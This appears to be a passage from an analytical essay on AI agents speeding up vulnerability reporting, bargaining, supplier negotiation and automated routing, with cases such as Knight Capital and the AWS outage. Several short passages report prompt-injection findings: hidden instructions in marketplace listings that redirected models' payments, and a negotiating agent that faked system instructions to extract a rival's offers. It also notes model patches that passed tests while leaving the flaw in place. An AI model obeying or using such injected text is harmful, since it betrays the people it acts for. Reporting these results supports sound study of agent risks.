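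This seems inconsistent with the 94.2 per cent of findings that Anthropic counts as true positives. Cornelißen explains that the rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about 17 per cent of the total, and that it counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Claude's severity ratings also do little to help maintainers decide which reports to read first, because it rates most findings as urgent. In an analysis Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

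On 26 October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity security flaws and asked people to post them publicly, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Security teams normally handle such reports privately so that attackers cannot read about a flaw before it is fixed. curl gave up this protection for less serious flaws because public reports take less handling and anyone can help sort them. The trade was probably sensible, but it is also an example of oversight saturation leading an organisation to drop a safeguard.

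A finder can avoid much of this by searching more slowly. Cornelißen's own scanner checks each finding and attaches reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. Those 96 fixes are fewer than Glasswing has produced on either count, but maintainers had to read far less for each one.

### How much of the backlog matters

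Across the industry, the bodies that number security flaws had recorded more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of them with the help of AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent. VulnCheck credits 442 numbered flaws to Anthropic and knows of attackers using two of them.

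These figures make the backlog less alarming, since most of the unfixed flaws will probably never hurt anyone. But 1.4 per cent of 100,000 flaws is still 1,400, and if that share holds, doubling the total doubles the number exploited. Maintainers also cannot tell in advance which flaws attackers will choose, so they have to evaluate far more than 1,400.

The people who fix software flaws will soon have less time to do it. When researchers report a flaw privately, they usually set a deadline after which they will publish it, fixed or not. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws, and to 45 for others, from January 2027. Anthropic says the old deadline assumed that fixes moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, and it no longer believes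 either. The concern that others will find the flaw is persuasive, because keeping it secret for 90 days does little good if an attacker's model can find it in 20. The claim that fixes no longer move at human speed is harder to reconcile with the ledger, and Anthropic had let some serious flaws pass the 90-day deadline without publishing them. The new policy does exempt findings that no person has reviewed, and it allows more time for flaws that cannot be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

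### Whether congestion cancels the gains

Hadfield and Koh ask whether agents that search on people's behalf might cause enough congestion to erase the gains from lower search costs. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to reduce search costs and add congestion, and they regard the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

The answer will depend partly on the size of the transaction. Suppose the suppliers from the opening example quote prices spread evenly between £90 and £110 a unit. The expected lowest price from n quotes is 90 + 20/(n + 1) pounds. That gives £95 for three quotes and about £90.20 for 100, a saving of £4.80 a unit. The 97 extra quotes take the suppliers 48.5 hours, which costs them £1,455 at £30 an hour. On an order of 1,000 units the buyer saves £4,800, so the wider search is worth it even after counting the suppliers'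 time. On an order of 100 units the buyer saves £480, and the search wastes about £1,000 overall. The buyer's agent will run it anyway, because the buyer does not pay for the quotes. (Suppliers would eventually recover the cost by raising their prices, so buyers as a group would pay for it after all.)

Easy search can also produce poor matches, even without congestion. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" look for partners on people's behalf. The clones can search an unlimited population but represent those people slightly inaccurately. When a good match depends on many characteristics, these small errors add up, and a person does better by meeting just two others face to face. This is a concern when hiring or choosing a business partner, but much less so when buying consumables on price and delivery date.

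Congestion gets worse if agents all pick the same recipient. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated 50 companies whose agents chose among 20 freight carriers every day for 30 days. Each agent ranked three carriers, and the load went to the first with room for it. On the first day, agents built on GPT models sent 34 to 38 of their 50 requests to the same carrier, and Claude and Gemini agents favoured that carrier too. Rising prices then spread the demand, since a carrier with requests for three times its capacity raised its price by 20 per cent for the next day. But showing agents more than about ten carriers increased the crowding again for GPT and Gemini agents, though not for Claude agents.

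Recipients can use agents too. If a supplier's agent prepares quotes for 10 pence each, the 97 extra quotes cost less than £10, and the wider search pays off even on the small order. In curl's case, a sorting agent that kept the reports of all six real flaws and rejected nine in ten of the false alarms would have left about eight reports to read instead of 25.

If a sorting agent rejects a real flaw, a person may never see it. Senders can also write for the agent instead of the reader. In the Magentic Marketplace, some businesses added fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but with GPT-4o and two small open models, the hidden instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. The same trick worked on the manufacturer's purchasing agent forty times.

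Sorting also helps only if reading is the bottleneck. Once a maintainer has confirmed a flaw, someone has to fix it without breaking the program. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the software behaved. Often they fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers chose hard cases, and newer models may well do better, but for now a skilled engineer has to check the repair.

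Recipients can instead make it harder to approach them. An employer with too many AI-written applications can add a test or a longer form. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), a mathematical model of hiring, shows that the employer may choose a demanding procedure even when a ranking that required no effort from applicants would have found equally good people. This happens because the employer cares about the quality of the match and does not do the extra work itself.

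In the freight simulation, publishing each carrier's remaining capacity for the day cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus, while shuffling the lists or mixing models from different companies had no clear effect. Anthropic similarly agrees on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending them many findings. But the agreement binds only Anthropic, so a maintainer who has agreed to ten reports a week can still receive a hundred from people using other models.

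## Bargaining: what a faster negotiator gains

A supplier would sell a batch of parts for £200,000 or more, and a manufacturer would pay up to £300,000. Any price in between benefits both, and the £100,000 difference is the surplus they bargain over. The supplier's AI agent can make a counteroffer in one minute. The manufacturer needs a day because a manager must approve each one. The standard economic model of bargaining predicts that the supplier will get almost the whole surplus. However, this prediction depends on the losses from delay, which are so small that almost any other factor in a real negotiation can outweigh them.

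### The alternating-offers model

Ariel Rubinstein published the model in 1982, and *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains it and its later extensions. Two sides have a surplus of 1 to divide. Side 1 proposes a division. Side 2 either accepts it or, after a delay, makes a counteroffer, which side 1 can accept or answer in the same way. The exchange has no fixed end, and neither side is bound by its earlier offers. Both sides would rather have a given amount sooner than later, and each knows how impatient the other is.

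A side accepts an offer if it could do no better by refusing. It can threaten to refuse a good offer, but the other side will ignore the threat because carrying it out would hurt the side that made it. Rubinstein proved that only one division is stable under these conditions, and that the two sides agree on it at once.

Rubinstein gave both sides the same delay between offers. To see what speed is worth, let side 1 take time Δ₁ to make a counteroffer and side 2 take time Δ₂, and let them discount future money at rates r₁ and r₂. Side 1 values £1 received after its own delay at a = exp(−r₁Δ₁) pounds now, and side 2 values £1 received after its own delay at b = exp(−r₂Δ₂) pounds now. Let x be side 1's share when it makes the offer, and y be side 2's share when side 2 does.

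Side 1 offers side 2 exactly what side 2 would gain by refusing, waiting Δ₂ and making its own offer, so 1 − x = by. By the same reasoning, side 2 offers side 1 exactly enough to accept, so 1 − y = ax. Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1 − x = b(1 − ax), and therefore:

x = (1 − b)/(1 − ab)

When both delays are short, 1 − b is close to r₂Δ₂ and 1 − ab is close to r₁Δ₁ + r₂Δ₂, so side 1's share approaches:

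r₂Δ₂/(r₁Δ₁ + r₂Δ₂)

Two sides with the same discount rate and the same delay each get half. A side twice as fast as the other gets two-thirds, and so does a side equally fast but twice as patient.

### One minute against one day

The supplier can refuse an offer and reply a minute later, whereas the manufacturer has to wait a day after each refusal. A day has 1,440 minutes, so at equal discount rates the supplier's share is 1,440/1,441, or about 99.9 per cent, and the manufacturer gets £69 of the £100,000. It hardly matters who makes the first offer.

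The formula gives the same split whether the discount rate is 1 per cent a year or 20. At 10 per cent, a day's delay costs about 0.03 per cent of the surplus, or £27, and a minute's delay costs about 2 pence. The manufacturer in the model accepts nearly £50,000 less than an even split would give it, because holding out would cost it £27 a day. Most finance directors would hold out for at least a week, but in the model this would be pointless because both sides are certain that waiting will never make the other more generous.

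A small extra cost can reverse the result. If each counteroffer costs the supplier a fraction k of the surplus, perhaps because someone has to check it, the supplier's share becomes (1 − b − bk)/(1 − ab). At £14 per counteroffer, the share falls from 99.9 per cent to 49 per cent. At £28, which could easily be the cost of half an hour of a manager's time, the manufacturer gets nearly everything. Binmore and colleagues describe a similar result for two sides that each pay a fixed cost per period of delay and do not discount. The side with the lower cost takes all or nearly all of the surplus, however small the difference.

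Outside options matter even more. If another supplier would leave the manufacturer with £20,000 of surplus, the first supplier has to offer at least that much, and its own share falls to 80 per cent. Binmore and colleagues show that an outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than its holder would get by bargaining. The manufacturer, as the slow side, expects only £69 from bargaining, so almost any rival supplier would help it. A faster negotiator should therefore gain most against counterparties with no outside option.

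This assumes that a side can walk away only after refusing the other side's offer. Avner Shaked studied markets in which traders close binding deals quickly by telephone and can also leave as soon as the other side refuses their offer. A trader can then present an offer as final, and the model has more than one equilibrium. The other side believes the threat to leave in some equilibria but not in others. Markets in which AI agents close deals in seconds probably resemble Shaked's telephone markets more than face-to-face bargaining.

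Real negotiators also don't know each other's limits, and this can make slowness useful. According to *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1992), a seller who values the goods highly loses little by waiting, so willingness to wait is evidence of a strong position. A seller whose agent always replies within a second cannot give this evidence. But a slow reply can lose the sale. Kellogg Insight's *In Price Negotiations, Every Second Counts* reports on bargaining between people on eBay. For products under $30, when sellers took twice as long as average to make a counteroffer, buyers were 9 per cent less likely to make another offer and were also more likely not to buy.

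Making both negotiators faster may speed up agreement more than it changes how they divide the gains. In *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers*, Perry and Reny let each side choose when to make an offer. If both sides can react instantly, they lose nothing to delay. If reacting takes time, agreement can be delayed, and the longest possible delay grows with the reaction time.

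### Negotiators who cannot concede

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) makes the opposing argument that a negotiator who has to ask for approval can gain from being unable to concede, because the other side must then accept the terms on offer or go without a deal. Buyers use this tactic when they say they would pay more but their boss won't allow it.

An agent's lack of authority helps its side most when the other side would lose a lot by waiting. Suppose a lorry leaves tonight with some empty space. The carrier would take £700 for the space and the shipper would pay £1,000, but the shipper's agent can offer no more than £800 until a manager returns tomorrow. The carrier will accept £800, since the space will be worth nothing tomorrow. By contrast, waiting a week for the manufacturer's manager would cost the parts supplier only about £190, so the manufacturer would gain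 very little from its agent's lack of authority.

The other side also has to believe in the limit. Binmore and colleagues follow Schelling in doubting that people can often commit themselves to holding out. If the other side can verify a limit in an agent's software, that limit is more convincing than a person's word.

If both sides use the tactic, they may lose the deal. Suppose the carrier's agent cannot go below £850. The lorry then leaves with the space empty, even though any price between £700 and £1,000 would have suited both companies. Hadfield and Koh draw on Schelling's idea that a principal often does better with an agent who is less desperate to agree. They point out that an AI agent's preferences are much easier to choose than a human's, and warn of a "race to the bottom" in which principals make their agents ever more stubborn and destroy the surplus.

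*When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested what happens when a firm chooses its agent's patience. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations over the quantity and price of a supply contract. In most of them, the prompt told both agents what share of the deal's value each would lose per round, so that an agent with a patience of 0.9 lost 10 per cent. Patience levels explained 90 per cent of the variation that the experimental conditions produced in how agents split the surplus. Since a round took only seconds, a firm could tell its agent to bargain as if it lost more, or less, from delay than it really did.

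In Rubinstein's model, a more patient negotiator always does better. The sellers' results partly fit this, since seven of the nine models earned more as sellers when the prompt gave the firm's patience as 0.9 instead of its true value of 0.7. But when the true value was 0.9, five of the nine earned more as buyers if the prompt understated it. A firm can therefore change the result by changing one number, but it cannot rely on the theory to decide whether to raise or lower it. Each agent in the experiment also had the other's patience figure, which a real counterparty would probably conceal.

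### Bargaining against a clock

An agent that replies quickly may still fail to notice that time is running out. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar paired GPT-5.1 agents as a hiring manager and a job candidate and gave them four to six minutes to agree (*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, 2026). The clock advanced as if the agents were speaking at human speed.

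When the agents learned the time limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When each message also gave the time remaining, they reached a deal in 97. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a time limit, they reached a deal at least 98 per cent of the time. The countdown barely changed how generous the offers were, but it made agents much more likely to accept them. The effect varied between models, and GPT-5.1 is no longer current. A firm can tell its agent how much time remains, but about two-thirds of these negotiations failed even when agents had that information.

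In theory, a bargainer can benefit from not knowing the time. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025) shows that a bargainer who has lost track of time may rationally reject a final offer just before the deadline, and that an opponent who understands this will make a fairer offer. But in the hiring experiment, neither agent could see the clock, and most pairs ended with no deal.

### Project Deal

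Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in Slack, a workplace messaging service, without going back to the employees for approval.

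Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees did not know that the models differed, or which version's deals would be honoured. The deals that were honoured came from an all-Opus version, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

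| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Average fairness rating of deals | 4.05, against 4.06 for Haiku |

The price differences were each about a fifth of the median price of $12. A few individual differences were much larger. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

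The fairness ratings ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so both averages were almost exactly in the middle. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also produce averages like these, but people's rankings of their results did not clearly show the disadvantage either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

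The experiment tested the models' quality, not their speed. The software picked at random which agent went next, so an agent gained nothing by replying sooner. The result still matters for oversight. If people cannot tell that their agent got them a worse price, a firm that waits for staff to complain may take a long time to detect a weak negotiator. The firm would learn more by running the same negotiation with two models, as Anthropic did.

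The market was also friendly, with colleagues spending money their employer had given them. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. An approval step would almost certainly have stopped that purchase.

### Negotiation tournaments

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The 451 agents held 180,098 negotiations over second-hand furniture, rental terms and employment contracts.

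Agents instructed to be warm did better overall because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned fewer points and dominant ones earned more. Dominant agents also had longer conversations, and longer conversations were more likely to end without agreement. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was instructed to win by ruthless tactics. Other agents routinely walked away from it. This is some evidence against making an agent as stubborn as possible.

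The competition's overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. This takes time, but the competition measured efficiency in turns, so the preparation did not count against NegoMate. A firm gains little from a fast agent that will reveal the highest price the firm can pay. Another agent, Inject+Voss, sent messages that looked like system instructions and asked its counterpart to list its offers, from opening to final. It promised to keep the answers private, then used them to get a better deal.

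A freight tournament by de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, offers more direct evidence on speed, because it set a 90-second limit on each call to a language model. Nine open-weight models, all older than today's best, negotiated over freight prices in a simulated market. Four of them, acting for shippers, had these results:

| Model | Average time per call | Average profit per shipment | Share of shipments matched |
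|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 seconds | $549 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.2 seconds | $1,264 | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.0 seconds | $909 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 92.0 seconds | $4 | 2.5% |

Llama 3.3 took twelve times as long as the smaller Llama and earned more than twice as much. DeepSeek failed because it kept exceeding the 90-second deadline, which de Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute partly to running it on a single graphics card. Models in this market had to meet the deadline, but extra speed brought no visible benefit. A firm that needs a person to approve each offer would also miss the deadline, however well its agent bargained.

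The main tournament, which compared nine negotiating programs that did not use language models, shows that a quick deal can be a bad one. As a shipper, one program opened at about 94 per cent of the most it could pay, and carriers accepted immediately. It earned an average of $788 per shipment in the balanced market, while the other eight earned between $1,039 and $1,125.

### Negotiating with suppliers

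MIT Sloan says Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers at scale, but gives no figures for savings or for the share of talks that end in a deal. Walmart uses agents from Pactum for "tail spend", the many small contracts that buyers rarely have time to negotiate.

Agents can make small contracts worth negotiating because they cost less than human buyers, and this gain does not depend on pressuring a slower supplier. Suppose a firm has 1,000 suppliers with contracts of £5,000 each, and negotiation would save 2 per cent, or £100 per contract. If a buyer needs three hours at £40 an hour, each negotiation costs £120, so the firm sensibly leaves these contracts alone. If an agent costs £1 per negotiation, the firm saves £99,000 in total. The saving would be almost the same if the agent took a week over each contract.

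The best figures come from laboratory experiments. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the available surplus. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, though perfectly rational bargainers would in theory need only 1.25. Older models were the quickest group, at 2.75 rounds, but captured the least surplus, at 91.0 per cent. Each company's strongest model took 3.25 rounds on average and captured 98.9 per cent.

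The weaker models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 per cent for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. At the weaker models' rate, a firm negotiating with 1,000 suppliers would agree to about 192 such contracts, some at its own expense and some at a supplier's. An automatic profit check before acceptance would catch most of them without slowing the negotiations.

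Stronger models tended to get a larger share in Project Deal, but not always in this test. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the test, kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when selling to other companies' strongest models, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 per cent as a seller. Between strong models from different companies, swapping the buyer's and seller's models moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. On a surplus of £100,000, that is £7,000 to £18,000, hundreds of times the £27 that a day's delay would cost.

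### Many talks at once

A fast agent can negotiate with many counterparties at once, which creates problems that a single negotiation does not have. Suppose the manufacturer needs one batch of parts, and its agent sends firm offers to ten suppliers. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of accepting, three accept on average, and the chance that at least two accept is 85 per cent. The manufacturer may then have agreed to buy three batches when it needs, and can afford, only one, even if each contract is within the agent's spending limit.

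If the suppliers' agents also answer within a minute, the manufacturer can avoid this by making one firm offer at a time. Ten offers would take ten minutes at most. If each supplier needs a day, the same method could take ten days, so a fast agent has the most reason to send offers in parallel when its counterparties are slow. The manufacturer can also reserve the money for each offer before sending it, or make every offer subject to final confirmation. But a supplier may withhold its best price from a buyer who has not committed.

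Parallel agents can also exhaust a shared budget. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents with a common daily allowance for an online service. Each agent uses the service whenever this helps its own task, until the allowance runs out and all their work stops.

Reid and colleagues note that a firm that has made too many promises to other companies cannot reverse them on its own. Unless a contract turns out not to be binding, the firm needs the other company's cooperation, a cancellation clause or a court, all of which work at human speed. Reid and colleagues suggest agreeing cancellation periods for high-value deals in advance.

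Every agreement in the freight tournament was provisional, which prevented conflicting promises. In the balanced market, nine shippers and nine carriers held 81 negotiations at once. A matching procedure then paired each shipper with at most one carrier, taking into account that shippers prefer low prices and carriers prefer high ones. At most nine agreements became shipments, and the procedure discarded the rest.

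This protected the principals from excessive commitments, but an agreed price no longer guaranteed any business. One carrier program had trained only in isolated negotiations. When carriers were scarce, it earned significantly more than all eight rivals. When shippers were scarce, only 16 per cent of its negotiations ended in a match, compared with 62 per cent in the balanced market, because it had never lost an agreed deal to a competitor in training. A firm that tests its agent against one counterparty at a time would miss this weakness.

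Mismatched rules can also cause a deadlock. A buyer's agent may need a confirmed delivery date before it can issue an order, while the supplier's agent may need an order before it can confirm a date. Both agents can follow their instructions and exchange thousands of messages without making progress. A person would probably call the other company and settle it, but an agent can do this only if it has authority to make an exception or knows when to escalate.

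Mismatched meanings are harder to notice, because the deal appears to go through. Reid and colleagues warn that two companies' agents can use the same data field, such as "authorised", in different senses. The buyer's agent might mean that a manager has approved the budget, while the supplier's agent takes it to mean that the order is final and starts production. A shared message format does not prevent this, since both agents have filled in the field correctly. The companies have to agree beforehand on what the terms mean and test their agents together. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, expect such miscoordination, as well as conflict and collusion, when agents negotiate copyright licences. They call for supervision that can correct these failures before they spread through the market.

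## Routing: automated choices of where orders, traffic and work go

A router is software that chooses where something goes next. An insurer's router, for example, might score each desk that could handle a water damage claim by adding the desk's expected wait in days to a penalty for lacking the right specialists, then send the claim to the desk with the lowest score. A property desk with a four-day wait and no penalty scores 4, and a general desk with a one-day wait and a penalty of 5 scores 6, so the claim goes to the property desk. The router then updates that desk's expected wait before it takes the next claim.

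A manager made this decision when setting the penalty at five, perhaps in a meeting a year ago, so nobody at the insurer experiences the dispatch itself as a decision. With a penalty of two, the general desk would have scored 3 and received the claim. If the router handles 1,000 claims a day and the insurer reviews the rule once a year, one human decision governs about 250,000 dispatches. The insurer can discuss a rule for as long as it likes before using it, but after that the router applies any mistake in the rule as fast as it handles claims.

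AI agents now do some of this routing, but the best-documented failures involve conventional software. Those failures are still relevant to agents because much of the damage came from how long people took to understand and stop what the software was doing.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the order router at Knight Capital, a US broker, traded millions of shares that no customer had asked for, and Knight lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

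Knight's router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues. An old router function called Power Peg counted the shares it had traded so it would stop once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anything had switched it on.

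In July 2012 Knight updated its router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a yes/no flag that had once switched on Power Peg, which Knight meant to delete at the same time. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

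From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 parent orders with the reused flag, ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

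In about 45 minutes, Knight's router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own. The trading also affected other investors, because in 37 of the stocks Knight accounted for over half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

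Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account when the market opened, so they spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong and what to do. The account had a $2 million limit, which the positions passed in less than a second if they grew at an even rate, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system was at fault.

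Knight Capital's staff looked for the cause while the router continued to trade. They once tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

If the loss grew evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. But Knight had given its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting would also have delayed customers' genuine orders, so someone without clear authority might well keep looking for the cause instead.

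A simple double-check of the installation would have helped even more than a faster response. The SEC concluded that it could have prevented the whole episode, and it would probably have delayed the release by minutes. Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices. It corrected that system but did not consider broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its rule on pre-trade checks.

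### Navigation apps and local roads

Knight could have switched off its own router, but a town cannot switch off the navigation apps that send drivers down its streets. Each app is designed to find the fastest route for its own user.

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that this can make everyone slower, even after someone builds a new road. In a standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through A or through B. The travel times are:

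- **Start to A, and B to End:** T/100 minutes each, where T is the number of drivers on that road.
- **Start to B, and A to End:** 45 minutes each, however many drivers use them.

The drivers split evenly, because otherwise some could save time by switching. With 2,000 on each route, everyone takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Suppose the government adds a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to go from Start to A, across the link and on to End takes about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, which saves 25. Others follow until all 4,000 use the link, and the journey takes 4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes. Nobody gains by going back to an old route, since that would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. The new link therefore adds 15 minutes to each driver's journey, or 1,000 hours in total each time they all make the trip.

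A central router could do slightly better than closing the link. The lowest possible average trip is about 64.7 minutes, with 500 drivers using the link and taking 45 minutes while the other 3,500 take 67.5. However, an app that did this would hide a much faster route from most of its users, who would probably switch to another app.

The effect depends on the layout of the roads. When travel times rise linearly with traffic, an extra road can increase total travel time by at most a third. The effect seems to occur on real roads too. When New York temporarily closed 42nd Street in 1990, congestion in the area fell.

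Shortcuts also affect the people who live along them. Leonia, a borough in New Jersey, is about a mile from the George Washington Bridge into New York, and drivers had used it as a detour for decades. In WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), the police chief blamed apps such as Waze for steering thousands of cars a day through the borough, which had only 18 officers.

*Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (Bariso, 2018), a county court opinion, describes Leonia's first response. On 4 December 2017 the council voted to close certain streets to through traffic, and the following month it added a penalty of $200 or up to 15 days in jail. Jacqueline Rosa sued the borough on 30 January 2018. She lived in a nearby town, according to the Associated Press' *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*. The state's transport department later joined the case, and on 30 August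 the court struck down the restrictions because they affected a state road and Leonia had not asked the department for approval.

In September the council passed new restrictions covering about 55 streets for nine hours a day. The state's transport commissioner rejected these as well, saying that a borough had no power to ban through traffic. In March 2020 the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division's *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020) sent the matter back because the commissioner had not reviewed Leonia's traffic evidence. She reviewed it and rejected the restrictions again that October. In April 2022 the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division's *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022) upheld her decision. That was more than four years after the first vote, whereas an app can change a driver's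 route in seconds.

During the long review, the commissioner found a reason to doubt Leonia's diagnosis. She said the state's traffic counts showed that drivers leaving the highways to cut through the borough were not the cause of its traffic patterns. Leonia was still relying on a study from 1998, years before drivers had apps like Waze, so the apps may have worsened an old problem rather than caused it. The commissioner also thought the restrictions would create more traffic problems and hazards. Leonia argued that three years of traffic counts supported its case. The court did not settle the question itself because it defers to the department's expertise unless a decision is clearly unreasonable.

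The closures changed the maps the apps used, although Leonia could not make them stop choosing the fastest route. CBS News reported that Waze and other apps were showing the streets as off-limits to non-locals, and that the borough had to tell them to reverse this after the August 2018 ruling.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other companies, had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began with software that routes requests to DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. A program reaches DynamoDB by first looking up the database's name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses.

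AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this software works. One component, the Planner, monitors the machines that receive requests and regularly writes a new plan for sharing the traffic among them. A second component, the Enactor, puts these plans into effect, and AWS runs three copies of it so that the system keeps working if one fails.

On 19 October one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked only at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its own, which the second Enactor deleted because it was out of date. The deletion immediately removed every address for the database in AWS's northern Virginia region and left the system unable to apply further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

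The slow Enactor's check was correct at first but out of date by the time the Enactor acted. Human approval can go out of date in the same way. If a manager approves a purchase on Monday and an agent places the order on Friday, the price may have doubled.

| Time (Pacific) | Time elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | – | Database addresses disappear |
| 12:38 am | 50 minutes | Engineers identify the cause |
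| 2:25 am | 2 hours 37 minutes | Engineers finish restoring the addresses |
| 4:14 am | 4 hours 26 minutes | Engineers begin limiting work and restarting the system that manages physical servers |
| 9:36 am | 9 hours 48 minutes | Engineers turn off automatic rerouting in the load balancers |
| 2:20 pm | 14 hours 32 minutes | AWS's end time for the event |

Most of the outage came after the engineers had fixed the original fault. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so the engineers proceeded carefully.

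A second routing system, AWS's load balancers, then made things worse. Load balancers spread requests across servers, regularly test whether each server is healthy and stop using those that fail. That morning they were testing new servers before the servers' network settings had arrived, so healthy servers failed the test, dropped out of service and came back when they passed the next one. In some cases the automatic rerouting removed capacity that customers needed, so the engineers turned it off.

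Google, like AWS, had an automated change spread this fast in 2025. According to Google's report on an outage that June, quoted in Willison (2025), a faulty policy change reached its systems worldwide within seconds, although Google had released the underlying software region by region.

Fast rerouting also protected some AWS customers. Those who kept copies of their database in other regions could still connect to the copies, while those who relied on northern Virginia could not make new connections to the database for at least 2 hours and 37 minutes. If an online shop takes £1,000 a minute, waiting for the repair would cost it at least £157,000 in sales. Software that switched to a copy within a minute would limit the loss to £1,000, but the shop would lose £30,000 if a manager took half an hour to approve the switch.

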